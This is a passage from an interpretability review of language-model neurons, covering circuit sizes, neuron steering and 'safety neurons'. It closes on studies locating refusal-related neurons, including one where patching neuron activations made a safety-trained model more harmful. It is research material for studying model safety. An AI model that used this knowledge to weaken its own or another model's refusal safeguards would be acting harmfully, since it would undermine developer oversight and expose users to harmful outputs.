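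The grammar test used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Most interesting behaviours don't come with such pairs, so Arora and colleagues repeated the test without them. Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units they tried. They then used the same approach on 50 questions about state capitals, this time in the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B.

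One question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, without writing down the step in between. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens, and kept every neuron that supplied at least 0.5% of it. This gave a circuit of 257 neurons. Using the automated descriptions that Choi and colleagues had written for this model, they then picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

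| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mostly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | All four mention the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

These groups match the ones Jack Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 using learned features in a different model. The match suggests that both methods detected real steps in the reasoning, although Arora and colleagues already knew about the earlier groups when they sorted their neurons.

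The researchers also changed each group's activations to test its label. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model answer with the capital of a different state, as expected if the label is right. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. In most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. The researchers could choose how strongly to change each group, so they had some room to find a setting that worked.

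The six-part explanation covers only 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons, or 9%. Arora and colleagues chose those 23 because they were easy to interpret, so we can't infer from them how interpretable the other 234 are. Some of the others are probably needed for any answer, for example to keep the sentence grammatical. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built an automated pipeline that clusters a circuit's neurons and describes the clusters.

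### Facts spread over related neurons

None of the 23 descriptions contains the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet the model answers correctly, which simple addition could explain. Suppose the Texas neurons together raise the scores of Austin, Houston and Dallas by 2 each, and the capital neurons together raise the scores of Austin, Sacramento and Albany by 2 each. Austin gains 4 and no other city gains more than 2, so the model answers "Austin" even though no neuron stores the fact. If each group has several neurons, removing one lowers Austin's lead slightly but doesn't change the answer.

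This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. It may also explain why the knowledge neurons in BERT accounted for only part of the probability of the right answer.

For someone trying to understand a model, how closely related the neurons are matters more than how many there are. Fifty neurons that all concern Texas, cities or capitals are much easier to follow than fifty that seem unrelated to the question, because a reader can sort the first fifty into a few groups. Editing or deleting one fact is harder, because the neurons that help with Austin may also help with Houston, and changing them could damage both.

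But how related the neurons seem depends partly on what the judge already knows. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mostly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Both make sense to someone who knows the answer is Austin, but few other people would guess that a neuron for words ending in "un" had anything to do with Texas.

### Whether a circuit is the only one

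Even if changing a group of neurons changes the answer, the model may not need the whole group, and other groups might have had the same effect. In an example from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the film's villain. After researchers removed 18 neurons related to the film, it answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons, compared with 0.91 when the researchers removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

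In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, published the following month, Ömer Tekin Yavuz examined how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 possible subsets. The models were much smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

The main experiment used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz first gave the model only the first step, whose answer is "France", and recorded the activations of 12 neurons. Copying those activations into the model as it processed the full question usually made it prefer "France" to "Paris", while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

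| Model | Questions tested | Answer changed with all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that changed it | Questions with two separate subsets that each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

No question needed all 12 neurons. For more than half of the questions whose answer changed, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might have presented it as *the* circuit for that question, but might have found the other with a slightly different method.

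Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model's original lead for the right answer was small, and for 4 of the 13 on which it was large. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results and calls this observation exploratory. One would expect this pattern if the neurons' effects add up, because overturning a small lead takes fewer neurons, which leaves enough for a second group.

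These figures may make the answers look easier to control than they are. The models could answer only about half of the original two-step questions and typically failed by stopping after the first step, so the intervention pushed them towards an error they were already prone to. Some of its effect was also plain disruption, because activations copied from an unrelated two-step question removed almost all of the model's preference for the right answer.

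The groups transferred to new wordings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions. This suggests that each group handled the content of a particular question rather than two-step reasoning in general. Explaining two-step reasoning as a whole would require finding many such groups, or whatever they have in common.

Yavuz's other experiment shows that a group of neurons can affect an answer without encoding it. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same group also reduced the preference on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same whatever the question was, so they couldn't have determined which capital the model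 preferred. The model seems to rely on these neurons as a constant background signal.

Given that result, some of the 234 unexplained neurons in the Dallas circuit may carry no information about Dallas. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to that circuit relative to zero, so a neuron with a large, constant activation could pass the threshold. The grammar test with pairs of sentences avoids this problem because it scores each neuron by how much its activation differs between the two sentences, so a constant neuron scores close to zero.

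### Counting neurons across a whole model

A circuit covers one behaviour. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to make nearly all its predictions as well as it does with every neuron. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends the token to a few experts, which are small separate MLPs with 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 neurons with the strongest activations (7.8%) raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

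The model also has a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. In November 2026, inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. This is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons in each layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%. However, keeping the whole shared expert includes neurons the model doesn't need. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed about 550 in each layer for the same 2.9% rise in loss, or 12% of them, which is still a small share but well above 7.8%.

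The same study covered 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Within each family of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
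| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The share it needs is lower, but by less than half, so it still needs far more neurons. The falling share supports the view that larger networks divide their work more cleanly. But someone who wants to follow a computation has to examine every neuron involved, and 286,000 for one token is far more than a person could read.

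These counts cover everything the model needs to predict all kinds of text, so they are not circuit sizes for a single behaviour. The 200 neurons for verb agreement, by comparison, only separate two forms of a verb. The method also keeps neurons with strong activations, whether or not they affect the prediction. A method that chose neurons by their effects might need far fewer.

The limit of 2.9% may also be less strict than it looks, because some of a model's loss comes from unpredictability in text that no model could remove. If the loss is 2.0 and 1.7 of it is unavoidable, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058, almost a fifth of the 0.3 that better training could still remove. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a similar point about SAEs. Replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's approximation raised the loss by a seemingly modest amount, but usually made the model only about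 as good as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Nanda agreed in reply, but noted that a change in loss is hard to convert reliably into computing power.

Results from a mixture-of-experts model may not carry over to dense models either. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widened when the router used fewer experts at a time. Some of this gap may arise because the router sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

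At the other extreme, the post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that most MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a dense model, are active much of the time and polysemantic. It suggests that developers could train models whose important behaviours depend on few neurons, and cites OpenAI's experiments with transformers in which most weights are zero. Those models have smaller, less tangled circuits.

### Readable neurons and an understood model

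Several researchers objected that Cammarata's essay made the field look much closer to understanding language models than it is. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments from an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts gave Arora and colleagues feedback on an earlier version of their paper on neurons.

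Hilton's 0.01% does not contradict Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, because the two figures concern different things. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand, so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgement of how much work remains. Even with a description of every neuron, they would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

The number of possible combinations of neurons grows much faster than the number of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 100 billion pairs in which one neuron is in an earlier layer and could influence the other. Most of those pairs matter very little on any given input, and circuit tracing can find many of the pairs that matter more. But each circuit traced so far explains only how the model answers one kind of question that a researcher chose. A full account would also have to cover the attention blocks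 and the behaviours that nobody has looked for yet.

Cammarata's answer to the problem of scale is to have AI agents run the experiments. A large team of agents could study a circuit of thousands of neurons, which would be too much for one person. People would then have to decide how far to trust the agents' explanations, and high scores for neuron descriptions have already proved misleading. The essay's strongest claim of understanding is about an image classifier, the improved InceptionV1, which Cammarata calls the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He doesn't say the same of any language model.

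According to *Media Monitor*, he also told MIT Technology Review that his findings are not a complete solution, which is consistent with Nanda's muted response to the essay.

Cammarata regards how much combinations of neurons matter as an open question. Yavuz's subsets offer a little evidence that the effects of single neurons mostly add up. In the two-step questions, the sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the effects of subsets. Subsets had about a fifth less effect than the sum, and only about 1% of pairs interacted strongly. A researcher could therefore learn most of what these groups did by studying their neurons one at a time. But each group had only 12 neurons, and Yavuz changed them only at the last token of the question, so longer chains of neurons acting on one another could still behave very differently.

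## Whether changing one neuron steers a model

When Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct their 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most of the answers from the capital to the state. This neuron, in layer 23, was the strongest contributor in its group. According to its automated description, it responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Other neurons can help produce an answer without giving much control over it.

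The researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25. At each setting, they recorded the probabilities of the correct capital (such as Austin), the state (Texas) and the city named in the question (Dallas).

The switch to the state is convincing, partly because the neuron's label predicts it. A model that has worked out "Texas" but lost the step of naming a capital should answer "Texas". The researchers also used the same neuron for every question, so they couldn't pick whichever one happened to work, and they never raised its activation above twice its usual value.

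But the intervention only had to make the model stop one step early, which smaller models often do by themselves. The neuron was also already active on these questions. Making a model do something it wasn't about to do usually takes a much stronger intervention, which can ruin the text.

### How hard to push

If changing a neuron's activation has no effect, and changing it much more makes the model repeat the same word over and over, the neuron may be useless for steering, or a strength in between may work. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) gives a way to compare changes to different neurons and a rule for when a change can work.

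A push adds t times the neuron's output vector to the residual stream. Liu writes v for this vector (w in the earlier formulas) and r for the residual stream, so the result is r + tv. In most current models, this is the same as raising the neuron's activation by t.

Every later block rescales the residual stream before using it, which removes its length and keeps only its direction. The effect of the push therefore depends on how far it turns the stream towards v. Liu measures this by the cosine of the angle θ between the stream and v, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

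Before the push, r and v are nearly at right angles for most neurons. The push then forms a right triangle, with one side of length ‖r‖ and the other of length t‖v‖. If B is the push at which the two sides are equal, then

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

g = t / B

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Liu calls B the coherence budget. In six models, the measured cosines matched this formula to two decimal places.

Take a residual stream of length 20 and an output vector of length 0.5, so that B is 40. Suppose that the model switches from English to Chinese when cos θ reaches 0.3, and that its text collapses into repetition when the push reaches 1.4 times B:

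| Push, t | Length added | g | cos θ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | English |
| 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.31 | 0.30 | The model switches to Chinese |
| 40 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Chinese |
| 56 | 28 | 1.40 | 0.81 | The text collapses |

Any push between about 12.6 and 56 gives readable Chinese, a range Liu calls the control window. Such a window exists only if the behaviour changes at a smaller cosine than the one at which the text collapses.

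Experiments that push every neuron with the same strength can mislead, because a push's effect depends on its size relative to the neuron's budget B. Suppose a researcher pushes three neurons by 30, and all three have the same thresholds as the neuron in the table, so each could switch the language at the right strength. If their budgets are 10, 40 and 200, then g is 3, 0.75 and 0.15. The text collapses for the first neuron, the language changes for the second, and nothing happens for the third.

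To find out how large a push makes text collapse, Liu pushed randomly chosen neurons in eight models and measured how repetitive the output became. In seven of the models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the average push that caused collapse was between 1.37 and 1.79 times the budget. The budget explained 76% of the variation between neurons in the push that caused collapse in Qwen3-4B, but only 25% in Phi-3.5-mini.

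Gemma-3-4B was far more fragile, and its text collapsed at 0.31 times the budget. At that point cos θ is 0.31/√(1 + 0.31²), or about 0.296, so a behaviour that needs a cos θ of 0.3 would appear only after the text had collapsed. With the lengths in the example, the text would collapse at t = 12.4, just before the language changed at t = 12.6. Both thresholds are estimates, and the gap between them is too small to tell whether such a switch is possible.

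Liu has a stronger reason to think that single neurons can't steer Gemma models. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 rescale the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, so cos θ doesn't rise above 0.19 however high a researcher sets one neuron's activation. They could still add the neuron's output vector directly to the residual stream, but that would bypass the neuron.

Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to the fact that almost all the length of its residual stream lies along one dimension. A push that is small relative to the total length can therefore overwhelm the information in the other dimensions. The pattern across the eight models is only suggestive, because Phi-3.5-mini also concentrates much of its residual stream in a few dimensions, yet it was about as robust as the rest.

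### Two harmless switches

Changing one neuron can switch a model from English to Chinese. When Liu pushed neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, the model answered in Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt told it to answer only in English.

The other case is a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply instead of add. When the neuron is pushed, the model should answer "3 + 4 =" with 12. This is an unusually good test because each problem has only one correct product, so nobody has to judge whether the output counts as a success. The model kept adding until cos θ reached about 0.3, then switched abruptly to multiplying, and its output began to collapse at about 0.75. It still multiplied when the prompt included worked examples of addition.

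For each of these neurons, Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets. None of them caused the switch, and the model kept writing fluent English or giving correct sums. So the switch depends on which neuron is pushed, but with only ten tested per layer, as many as 28% of the layer's neurons might be able to cause it.

The threshold also depends on how long the model writes. When cos θ was 0.28 or more, the first word was already in Chinese, but at 0.20 the switch took about 96 tokens to appear on half the prompts. The arithmetic neuron had no effect before the eighth token at any strength Liu tried. A researcher who checked only the next token, as many circuit studies do, would have concluded that the neuron had no effect on arithmetic.

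The two switches also differed after Liu stopped pushing. The model mostly went back to adding, but it usually kept writing Chinese. To find out why, Liu gave the model the opening of a Chinese reply without pushing any neuron, and it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. The Chinese text already in the reply is therefore enough to keep the model writing in Chinese, and pushing the neuron is needed only to start it.

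Both neurons select something the model can already do. When the model calculates 3 × 4, the arithmetic neuron adds the same vector it would add for any other numbers, and the rest of the network does the multiplication. This helps explain how one neuron among hundreds of thousands can have such a large effect, and it suggests that single neurons will be better at switching between existing behaviours than at adding new ones.

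Not every choice between existing behaviours has such a neuron. Liu also searched for a neuron that would make a model answer in a particular format and didn't find one. Other neurons have to be changed more before they affect the model's behaviour. One in Qwen3.5-2B, which makes the model declare simple sums "mathematically impossible", takes effect only when cos θ is about 0.6.

### Predicting which neurons will work

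The control-window rule is nearly true by definition, as Liu acknowledges. If steering means changing the behaviour without ruining the text, the behaviour has to change before the text breaks down. The rule is useful only if researchers can work out both thresholds before they push the neuron.

Liu tested this on 15 neurons in five models, recording each prediction in advance. Liu used the model's weights and one run on ordinary text to estimate where the text would collapse, but used only the kind of behaviour to estimate where the behaviour would change. All 15 neurons were involved in safety behaviour, so the test provides little direct evidence about harmless switches.

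The method correctly predicted whether a neuron could steer the model for 11 of the 15 neurons. Ten of the 15 could steer it, so always predicting "yes" would have been right ten times. One extra correct prediction is not evidence that the method works, and Liu puts more weight on the collapse predictions, which were off by an average of 0.14 on the cosine scale. The average error was about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers.

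These errors in the cosine correspond to large errors in the strength of the push, because cos θ rises slowly when the push is already strong. In the example above, the text collapses at a cosine of 0.81. An error of 0.14 either way gives a range from 0.67 to 0.95, which corresponds to pushes from 36 to about 120. An error of 0.07 narrows the range of pushes to about 44 to 74. A researcher can use the method to choose a sensible range of strengths, but still has to test them.

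Liu doesn't count any of the four wrong verdicts as a violation of the rule. For example, the rule predicted that two neurons in the last layers of Qwen models would be able to steer, but they had no effect at any strength that left the text readable. Liu's explanation is that too few layers remained after them to act on the change. Under criteria Liu set before the test, a neuron that never changes the behaviour has no threshold to compare, so it can't contradict the rule. This is consistent, but it makes the rule harder to refute, and anyone who relied on those two predictions would still have been wrong.

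The threshold for changing a behaviour is the weaker part of the theory. Liu can't calculate it from the weights, and the known values already range from about 0.3 to 0.6. For a behaviour nobody has studied, a researcher has to steer the model to measure the threshold.

### Why gradients can miss a controlling neuron

Testing every neuron is as slow for steering as for tracing circuits, and the gradient is again a fast way to choose which ones to test.

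The trouble is that steering needs a large change, and a neuron can have almost no effect at first but a strong one later. Near the starting point, a simplified formula for the model's preference M is

M = M₀ + αc + ½βc²

where c is cos θ, α is the slope measured by the gradient, and β is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes. Suppose that M is the preference for multiplying over adding, and that M₀ = −2, α = 0.1 and β = 50. The model starts out adding, since M is negative. At c = 0.3, the gradient term contributes only 0.03, but the curvature term contributes 2.25. M is now 0.28, and the model multiplies. A ranking by gradient would put this neuron near the bottom.

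Among the 61 neurons Liu compared, the arithmetic neuron ranked last by gradient and first by curvature. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent by gradient. According to Liu, many controlling neurons write in a direction that doesn't directly favour the target output, and later layers turn the resulting small shift into a decision.

Gradients also favour neurons with long output vectors, because the same change in activation has a larger effect when v is longer. These neurons have small budgets, so a smaller push makes the text collapse. This should matter most when researchers push every neuron by the same amount instead of measuring pushes in units of B, which corrects for the difference.

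Curvature isn't a good way to search either. Liu scanned 200 neurons, and those with high curvature had no effect when pushed one at a time. The simplified formula also failed to predict where real behaviours change. A better method was to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, rank the neurons by how much their average activation differed, and test the top candidates by pushing them.

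Gradients can still help find neurons that steer a model. RelP, a gradient method with corrections for the model's nonlinear steps, found the "say a capital" neuron, which does change the answer. That neuron was already active, and the experiment only scaled its existing contribution up or down, so a method that estimates existing contributions had a good chance of finding it. Liu tested plain gradients on the next token and makes no claim about more elaborate versions. The two findings suggest that gradients are better at finding neurons that contribute to a model's current behavior than neurons that could produce a different one.

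### Pushing every neuron in one model

Liu's examples are neurons chosen because they seemed likely to work. The Neuron Persona Library's website *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* instead tested all 442,368 of the model's MLP neurons, pushing each one up and then down and asking, "Who are you?" Normally Qwen3-8B answers that it is a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, for example, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus."

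Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Each direction was counted separately, so the personas involve between 17,110 neurons, if every neuron produced a persona in both directions, and 34,220, if every neuron did so in only one direction. That is between 3.9% and 7.7% of the neurons in the model.

These were strong pushes. The library's strength scale is the same as Liu's g, apart from small differences in how the length of the residual stream is measured. Each push started at a strength of 1.25, where cos θ is about 0.78. If the reply was incoherent, the push was repeated at 1.0, then 0.75 and finally 0.5, where cos θ is 0.45, well above the 0.3 at which Liu's language neuron works. Building the library took almost 1.9 million replies, or more than two per push on average, so the strongest setting must often have produced incoherent text.

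The library doesn't show that neuron 271 represents smallpox. A researcher would also need to know what normally activates the neuron, and whether pushing it makes the model mention viruses when it answers other questions. All the replies answer the same short prompt, which leads the model to name an identity. Pushing the neuron might have changed the reply to a recipe request in a different way, or not at all.

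The library's method doesn't include a comparison with random directions of the same size, which would be useful. If 4% of random directions also gave the model a new identity, the result would show more about how easily a strong push disturbs Qwen3-8B than about its neurons. Liu's test of ten random neurons per layer can't replace that comparison, because Liu checked only whether they caused one particular switch.

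The replies are also somewhat unstable. About a third of replies to strong pushes change when the same prompt is processed in a different batch, which should only introduce tiny rounding errors. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 that the creators reran in three different batches came out the same. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies into categories, and no person has checked its labels.

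A weaker push on the same neuron might have produced a different persona, but the library can't show this because it keeps only the strongest coherent reply to each push. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. So pushing harder along a direction can change the behaviour it produces, not just strengthen it. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary neurons behave the same way. If they do, then in Liu's terms a neuron could have several thresholds, each for a different behaviour.

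### Small sets of units

Changing one neuron sometimes isn't enough to steer a model, and changing several at once can often give more reliable control. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) examines how few neurons can be changed to make a model perform a task. The experiments used Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on 12 tasks, such as translating a word from English to French, naming a country's capital and picking out the fruit from a list of words.

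The units in this study are coordinates of the outputs of attention heads, the parts that make up an attention block, rather than MLP neurons. As with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, there is less reason to expect any one of them to stand for a concept than there is for an MLP neuron. The results concern how few numbers a researcher needs to change, and don't show that each of those numbers has a meaning.

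To choose the units, Ernst and colleagues ran the model on prompts with ten solved examples of a task and on prompts with none. They used the average difference in each unit's activation as a starting point for how much to raise or lower it. They then estimated which units would most increase the probability of the right answer, changed those units' activations, and estimated again with the changes in place. They repeated this up to 50 times, revising which units they changed and by how much.

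The repetition matters because a single estimate can be badly wrong. On the translation task in Llama 3.2 3B, some of the 16 units that the estimate ranked as most helpful lowered the score of the correct French word. Units in different layers also affected each other, and a pair sometimes worked best when the researchers pushed one unit much harder than the other. Liu found something similar about gradients in a different part of the model.

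With this method, changing between 1 and 64 units was usually enough to make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt. That is fewer than 0.1% of the attention-head coordinates. Ernst and colleagues compared it with two other ways to get the same behaviour:

| Method | What it changes | How the small sets compared |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Adds one vector built from solved examples, which shifts thousands of coordinates | Better |
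| Ten-example prompting | Puts ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the activations alone | Often as good |

Small sets of units did clearly better when they were spread over several layers than when the same number came from one layer. So even a task that a few units can switch on doesn't seem to be located in one place in the model.

A model is fairly easy to steer on these tasks because it can already do them, and the intervention mostly has to indicate which one the researcher wants. For open-ended writing, Ernst and colleagues needed larger sets of neurons to match recent steering methods. They tested this on AxBench, where the goal is to make a model write about one of several hundred concepts.

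Changing many neurons doesn't guarantee control either. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) studied the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each one measures. They looked for neurons whose activations separated the statements about one trait from the rest.

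To change a model's answer from "extraversion" to "agreeableness", researchers set the agreeableness neurons to very high values and the extraversion neurons to very low ones. They measured the effect by using a probe to read the trait from a layer's activations and by checking which trait the model named.

For some traits, the interventions changed the probe's answer to the target more than 80% of the time. They changed the model's own answer to the target less often, about 50% of the time at best, and sometimes changed it to a trait that was neither the original nor the target. Changing answers at random to one of the four other traits would have produced the target about 25% of the time.

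The gap is understandable because Harada and Hamada chose neurons that separated the traits, and the probe had learned to separate the same traits from the same layer. Changing those neurons was therefore very likely to change what the probe detected. The model's answer also depends on how later layers use this information, and those layers may use other signals that the intervention didn't change.

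Harada and Hamada also changed many neurons at once. They changed the top 30% in a layer or in the whole model, which is more than 4,000 even in one layer. With only 60 statements, many of those neurons may have looked selective by chance. A smaller set, chosen for its effect on the answer, might work better, as Ernst and colleagues' sets did. The task was to classify statements about personality, so the study doesn't show whether these neurons could make a model more agreeable in conversation.

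### Neurons compared with trained steering methods

In most steering methods, researchers use examples to train or calculate a vector, then add it to the residual stream. The vector might be the difference between a model's average activations on formal and casual text. A neuron's output vector is also a vector in the residual stream, and the model already contains hundreds of thousands of them. If one of them fits the purpose, a researcher could use it without collecting examples or training anything.

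Shone and Dunlap tried this in open-weight models and found that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose the neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens readout, which estimates the words the neuron's output makes more likely. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which helps explain why its vector can be useful for steering.

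This is probably the most practical result in favour of single neurons. Because the method matches trained vectors without needing labelled examples, it is useful when examples are scarce or when a researcher wants to try many concepts quickly. A neuron is also easier to check, because a researcher can look up what normally activates it before using its output, whereas a trained vector is a list of thousands of numbers with no explanation.

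Steering a model with a neuron's output vector doesn't settle whether the neuron is the right unit for understanding the model. Adding the vector to the residual stream bypasses the gate that normally decides when the neuron fires, so success shows only that the vector is a useful direction. Even if concepts are spread across many neurons, at least one of the hundreds of thousands of output vectors would probably point close to a common concept.

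Steering also depends on choosing the right vector, and a description alone may not be enough to identify it. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a test with ten groups of three to five learned features. The features in each group had similar-looking descriptions, but only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt when researchers reversed its activation. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features appeared related to blue, but their short descriptions left out differences in what activated them and what they affected later in the model.

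These were learned features, but the same problem could easily arise with neurons, because researchers describe neurons in much the same way. That is a good reason to combine several kinds of evidence, as Shone and Dunlap do, and to test a few candidates instead of relying on the one with the best label.

Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered a model well for its own task, but together steered it towards an unrelated task. So a researcher who has tested two neurons separately can't assume that pushing both will give both effects. Ernst and colleagues' method deals with this by testing the whole set together, but it needs examples with known answers.

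## Whether refusal and other safety behaviour depend on a few neurons

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. Since one neuron can switch a model from English to Chinese, one neuron might also control whether it refuses. Researchers use the term "safety neurons" for neurons that contribute to refusal or other safe behaviour. Most research on them concerns refusal, which is easy to recognise in a reply.

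The evidence has two possible explanations. Safety training may create a small mechanism that researchers can separate from the rest of the model. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) takes this view, attributing a model's safety to a small subset of critical neurons. Alternatively, the training may create a redundant mechanism, in which many different sets of neurons can produce a refusal and each search method finds different ones.

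If the refusal mechanism is small and separable, different methods should find mostly the same neurons, and removing those neurons should stop refusals without affecting much else. If it is redundant, different methods should find different neurons that work about equally well, and other neurons should take over when researchers remove some.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

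In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety training. Their training method only rescaled the activations in the MLP blocks and did not change each neuron's weights, so a neuron kept its meaning and its activations could be compared between the two versions.

They ran both versions on the same text and gave each neuron a change score:

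change score = √(average of (activation before − activation after)²)

If a neuron's activations on three tokens are 1, 2 and 0 before training and 3, 2 and 1 after it, the differences are 2, 0 and 1. The score is √(5/3), or about 1.3.

A high score shows only that a neuron behaves differently after training. Chen and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring neurons cause safer replies by patching them, which meant copying their activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier version at every token of its reply. With about 20,000 neurons patched, the earlier version reached over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

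The 90% depends on how one measures performance. A stricter measure is the share of the improvement from safety training that patching recovers. The average scores on two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and HarmBench, give these shares:

| Model | BeaverTails | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 71% |

The 20,000 neurons account for most of the improvement, but on HarmBench between a fifth and a third of it comes from something else.

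When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95%. This is weaker evidence for a single, well-defined mechanism than it seems, because all five runs used the same data and the change score favours neurons that are very active anyway. Rescaling by 10% changes an activation of 10 by 1, but an activation of 1 by only 0.1, so very active neurons would tend to rank near the top in every run.

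The neurons were also hard to recognise as safety neurons from the tokens they promoted. In Llama 2, the top neurons promoted tokens unrelated to safety. Some promoted words for food, and others promoted conjunctions or closing brackets.

### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

Safety training can make a model less helpful, which developers call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues suggest this happens because safety and helpfulness depend on many of the same neurons. They trained versions of each model on seven sets of human preferences, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information from text, and ranked the neurons in each version by change score. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, while the others were much less similar to these two. High activity alone can't explain this pattern, because it would probably have made all the rankings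 similar.

Chen and colleagues then patched about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness. Giving the safety-trained Llama 2 the activations of the helpfulness-trained version raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its harm score by 9.7. Patching in the other direction lowered the helpfulness-trained version's harm score by 12.9 points and its helpfulness score by 3.5. The pattern was the same in Mistral and Gemma. They conclude that safety and helpfulness require different activations of the same neurons.

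This is evidence against a mechanism that researchers could remove or strengthen without affecting anything else, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A shared neuron can take different values on harmful and harmless requests, so it causes a conflict only when the model fails to tell them apart.

### Why estimates range from 5% to 0.01%

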